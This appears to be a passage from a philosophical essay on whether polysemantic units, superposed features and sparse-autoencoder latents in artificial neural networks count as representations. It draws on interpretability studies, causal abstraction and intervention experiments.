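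Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply to Ramsey that scientists should not abandon lines of research because of disputed philosophical arguments. This is sensible advice, and it would allow a neuroscientist to call a mixed unit a representation before anyone knows what the unit contributes. Ramsey could accept the label as a hypothesis, as long as some finding about the unit's role would lead the neuroscientist to withdraw it.

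## Polysemantic units and learned features in artificial networks

Neuroscientists can record and alter only a small share of a brain's cells, so it is hard to find out what any one mixed neuron contributes. Geiger and colleagues imagine researchers who could record all of a brain's activity and change any part of it, and they point out that people who study artificial networks are already in roughly this position. If the dispute about mixed-selective units were mainly due to missing data, it should be easiest to settle in these networks.

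### Polysemanticity, mixed selectivity and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several features that seem unrelated. Suppose a unit in a language model is active for French text and for any mention of dogs. If the two effects add, the unit is polysemantic and has linear mixed selectivity. A unit that is active only for French text about dogs has nonlinear mixed selectivity but is not obviously polysemantic, because it responds to a single combination of features.

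Superposition is a property of a whole layer of units, not of one unit. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks store more features than a layer has dimensions, which would explain why so many units are polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each feature has a direction, a list with one number per unit. The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's value. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap.

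A layer of two units can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair here. To read a feature back, a simple readout takes the dot product of the layer's activity with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Activity of the two units | Dot products for features 1, 2, 3 | Readout |
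|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when one feature is present. When two are present, each appears at half its value, and when all three are present they cancel out. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each feature is independently present on 1 per cent of inputs, only about one in a hundred inputs with any feature has more than one.

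The first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, but neither has an interaction term. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of directions can make every unit polysemantic while the directions stay at right angles, as in the rotated square of activity patterns described earlier.

Overlap also complicates experiments. When only feature 2 is present, adding feature 1's direction to the activity halves feature 2's readout. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives a limit on such side effects, which are small when the directions are almost at right angles.

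### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of vehicle

If networks use superposition, a unit's activity partly reflects many features at once, and a direction in activation space is a better candidate for the vehicle than a single unit. Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work in the 1990s on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used to explain the receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex.

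An encoder turns the activity x into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each number by a learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results. In a standard version, training reduces

‖x − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous z values, and λ sets the balance between them. The entries of the list are called latents, and there are often 32 times as many of them as there are dimensions in the activity.

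In the example, an autoencoder with latents for w₁, w₂ and w₃ could rewrite the activity (0.5, 0.87) as w₁ + w₂, recovering both features at full value, which the simple readout did not. But a fourth latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could rewrite the same activity by itself, at half the sparsity penalty. If features 1 and 2 often occurred together, training would favour this extra latent, and researchers would report their conjunction as a single feature, so arbitrary conjunctions can reappear as directions.

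The learned features also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features.

The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, some much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The best recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them frequently active. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity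 quite well from directions that had no part in producing it.

A latent is part of the tool researchers use to analyze the model. The model's later layers receive only the original activity, not the z values. Even an accurately recovered direction is therefore a candidate for a representational vehicle only if those layers respond to differences in activity along it.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

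Many latents have clear descriptions, such as "legal terminology". In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice.

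A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, basing each description on the passages that activated the latent most. It then used each description to judge which marked words in other passages would activate the latent. The scores were often similar for trained and randomised models, especially the larger ones, while the control scored near chance.

In a random network, a given word always produces the same input, so some of the regularities of text survive in the network's activity. In one randomised model, one latent responded to "small" and another to "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words and word fragments. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while latents in the randomised models tended to stay specific to one or a few words.

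One reply is that trained and random networks get similar scores because latents for single words are the easiest to describe, so autoencoders may also find learned features. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that scores of this kind did distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models have more abstract features and direct their criticism at the average scores.

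A good description of the random latent for "small" does little to establish that the latent is a representation. Its activity carries information about the word, but the random model predicts text very badly, so none of the model's later layers uses that information to do the task. Similarly, a random expansion carries information that isn't used for a task until a readout has learned to use it.

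Korznikov and colleagues instead used a fully trained model and restricted the autoencoder, keeping each of its directions close to a random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The restricted autoencoder scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. On a test of editing facts, the restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. A successful edit in this test might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

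"Close to random" needs qualification because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to move by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still surprisingly good. The editing method learns which latents to change together, so a group can produce an effect that no single latent would. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent's direction is a vehicle.

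### Testing one feature

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out the first two. Harding proposed testing the criteria with probes, which are decoders trained on a network's activity, and with other interpretability methods.

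Causal abstraction, which Harding later used with Geiger and Thomas Icard to explain what it is to implement a computation, gives the idea of use a more exact form. It compares a network L with an algorithm H and requires that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

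A simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. A network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair does, and a final step that compares them. The network has four hidden units:

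h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

It answers yes if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄.

The feature to test is whether the first pair of inputs matches. The unit h₁ is active only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so it is a nonlinear mixed unit with an interaction term of −1. If all inputs are equally likely, h₁ carries 0.31 bits of information about the match. Together, h₁ and h₂ carry the full bit, because both are silent when the inputs match and exactly one is active when they differ. The two units together therefore fully meet the information criterion, while h₁ alone meets it partly.

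An experimenter can test for use by running the network on the input (1, 0, 1, 1) and replacing hidden activity with the activity that another input produces. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

| Change | h₁, h₂ | Network's answer | Answer the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | No | No |
| Both units take their values from an input that begins 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
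| Both units take their values from an input that begins 0, 1 | 0, 1 | No | No |
| Only h₁ takes its value from an input that begins 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the first pair doesn't match in either the original input or the other one. If h₁ carried the algorithm's variable, swapping its value should change nothing, but the answer changes. Swapping both units always has the predicted effect, so the two units together are the vehicle for "the first pair matches".

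The second row also appears to be a case of misrepresentation. The first two inputs differ, but the units have the values that normally go with a match, and the network answers as if they matched. But an intervention can easily produce this sort of error, even in a gun's firing pin. Errors on ordinary inputs would be stronger evidence, particularly if replacing the suspected state with the correct one also corrected the answer. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* criticizes most interpretability research for not dealing with misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* drops the criterion, on the grounds that accurate or inaccurate representation does not explain anything on its own.

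The result of a causal test depends as much on the choice of algorithm as on the interventions. Another algorithm could have a separate variable for "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0", and h₁ would pass every test as the vehicle for that variable. In the extreme case, the algorithm is the network's wiring diagram, and every unit passes. Covariation has a parallel problem, because some combination of conditions always fits a unit's responses.

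Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for translation may also allow too many claims about representation. They describe an exact translation that replaces the variable for the second pair with a variable for the final answer. No information is lost, because once the value for the first pair is known, each of these variables determines the other. A theorist who allowed any such translation could say that the system has a state for its final answer at a stage when, on the usual description, it has only checked the pairs.

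Ramsey's 1997 argument about hidden units also still applies, since the units' formulas already determine every answer. Describing the network in terms of matching is useful because the same description would hold for networks wired differently, and because it lets us predict the results of interchange interventions.

### Decodable information and its effects

In larger networks, information that a decoder can find often has little effect on the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. Their 12-layer network learned to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, reaching perfect accuracy by the end of training. It had a summary token, an extra position that gathers information from the patches.

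Huang and Chang trained linear probes to decode the count from the activity at different positions. They also transplanted activity from one image into the same position and layer while the network processed another image. In one pair, the first image contained objects A and B and the second contained only A. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

| Activity | How well a probe reads the count | Effect of transplanting it |
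|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Weakly | Changes the answer |
| Object patches, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary token, final layers | High accuracy | Changes the answer |

The network's architecture partly explains the result in the second row. Such networks normally produce their answer from the summary token, so late in the network the patches have little or no way to affect the output. The count can still be read from the patches, but the network does not use it. The patches could therefore qualify as representations if carrying usable information is enough, but not if the network must actually use that information.

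The middle layers are more puzzling. When Huang and Chang transplanted object A's activity from the image with two objects, the network counted two objects in an image that had one. This looks like a misrepresentation of the count, but when the source image had three objects, transplanting one object's activity raised the answer from one to two, never to three. Huang and Chang note that an intervention alone cannot show whether the activity carries reliable information about the task or just transmits an intermediate signal. This is close to Ramsey's distinction between a representation and a causal mediator.

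Similar gaps appear in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a probe that tells true statements from false ones into sparse-autoencoder features. When they removed features to see how the model's behaviour changed, the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those the model used. Combining the probe with statistics on when each feature was active identified many more of the features that influenced behaviour.

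*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Replacing the internal state for one candidate answer with the state for another affected which candidate the model was about to write. Using a state from a different mention of the same candidate almost always left the candidate unchanged, and a random change of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the candidate's identity. The study did not establish that the state controlled the model's final answer, and it does not claim to meet the conditions for causal abstraction.

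### What complete access changes

These experiments would be very difficult in a brain. In an artificial network, researchers can follow the same units throughout training. They know every unit's inputs and weights, so they do not have to guess the function it computes from its responses. They can also run the same input twice and change one value the second time, which rules out a lapse of attention as the explanation for a different answer. They can compare a trained network with a random one of the same design.

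These advantages help mostly in testing whether a system uses a state, and they do not make every experiment conclusive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small model in which a recovered direction matched a known feature but pointed the opposite way. Pushing the activity along that direction drove the output below zero, and the network sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero even though the feature did affect the output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* also reports a first attempt to steer its reasoning models that failed a check of the method itself, and it draws no causal conclusion from that attempt.

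Interchange interventions avoid some of these problems because they use values the network reaches on real inputs. But combining half the activity from one input with half from another can still produce a pattern that never normally occurs. A change in the answer then shows what the network does in an unnatural state, which may be a poor guide to how it usually works.

### Selectivity in larger models

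A network's size may also affect whether its single units are good candidates to be representations. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that recur in independently trained models. They gave two models the same inputs (about 10 million words and word fragments for language models) and correlated the activity of every unit in one with every unit in the other. They counted two units as a match, and called them Rosetta Neurons, if each was the other's closest counterpart.

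In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches followed

number of Rosetta Neurons = c × (number of units)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. Vision models gave similar values. Ten times as many units therefore come with only about three to five times as many matches, and the matched units become a smaller share of the network. They also become more selective as models grow, while the rest of the population stays less selective. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size.

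Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which features compete for a limited number of units. The most useful features have nearly dedicated units, and the others share units in ways that differ from one network to the next. In this model, a larger network has more units that respond to one clear thing, but mixed units also make up a larger majority.

If a unit recurs in separately trained models, its tuning is much less likely to be accidental. A researcher could also use one model to predict what a unit in another will respond to, so that the description is chosen before the responses are seen. This still does not show that the model uses the unit as a representation. Dravid and colleagues used the activity of Rosetta Neurons to identify text from a particular area of computer code with almost perfect accuracy, but in that demonstration the researchers, not the model,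 were using the information.

The mixed-selective units, which are the majority, differ from one network to another, so the substitution argument about random expansion applies to them too if the networks perform equally well. The directions that these units jointly support may be more stable, but this is hard to check with autoencoders, because Paulo and Belrose found little overlap between the features that different autoencoders learn.

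### What philosophers say about language models

Mallory argues against looking for a single kind of vehicle in such networks. Directions in activity and the relations that attention heads compute between activities can both carry content. An attention head is a component that compares the activity at different positions in a text, using something like the dot products in the three-direction example. There may also be several formats. The numbers that a model first assigns to words can be mere labels, while other states have an order that matches an order in the world.

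According to Mallory, a relation between vehicles represents something only if the network has an operation that exploits that relation. Attention heads provide such an operation. Older recurrent networks, which compress a whole text into one state, do not compute relations between the activities for different words.

Facchin objects that patterns of activity at different times cannot be parts of one physical map. Transformers may avoid this objection because the activities for many words are available together, and attention heads act on the relations among them. A structural representation could therefore exist within a single run of the network. Its parts would be patterns across many units, so a single polysemantic unit would have a role only as a contributor to those patterns.

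Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some internal states of language models are about the world, even though the models may have learned only from text. On their account, to be about something, a state must carry information about it, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. Text carries information about the world indirectly, because the people who write it interact with the world. Further training for factual accuracy can meet the selection condition, since it favours states that help the model give true answers. They suggest more tentatively that training to predict text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained to predict moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces.

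This account excludes the latent for "small" in a random transformer, because no training selected the activity behind it. How it applies to a polysemantic unit in a trained model is less clear. Training may preserve a direction that helps the model answer questions about French while changing how much each unit contributes to it. The selected state would then be the direction, and the unit's other responses might be a side effect of several directions sharing the same units.

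A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the paper objected that people also tune simple feedback controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, account for error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict the effects of interventions. A controller with a well-tuned internal state could meet much of this list, so they may have to accept that the controller represents something very simple.

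They also think that a network's contents may be partly or wholly alien to human concepts. If so, it is harder to say when a unit or direction is in error. A researcher who cannot name the content needs other evidence of what would make the state accurate, such as the conditions under which its effects improve the model's answers.

According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs from the concepts in cognitive science and the philosophy of science in what it implies about content, the possibility of misrepresentation and use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly objects that "representation", which engineers usually use to mean an internal encoding that supports learning and generalisation, sometimes takes on the meaning it has in debates about the mind. Its main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis,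 which holds that different models' representations are converging because reality has a unified structure.

Rosetta Neurons are units that recur across separately trained networks. This recurrence is enough for an encoding in the engineers' sense, but it does not show that the units are representations. Similar training data could produce it whether or not any of the units stands for anything to the network that contains it.
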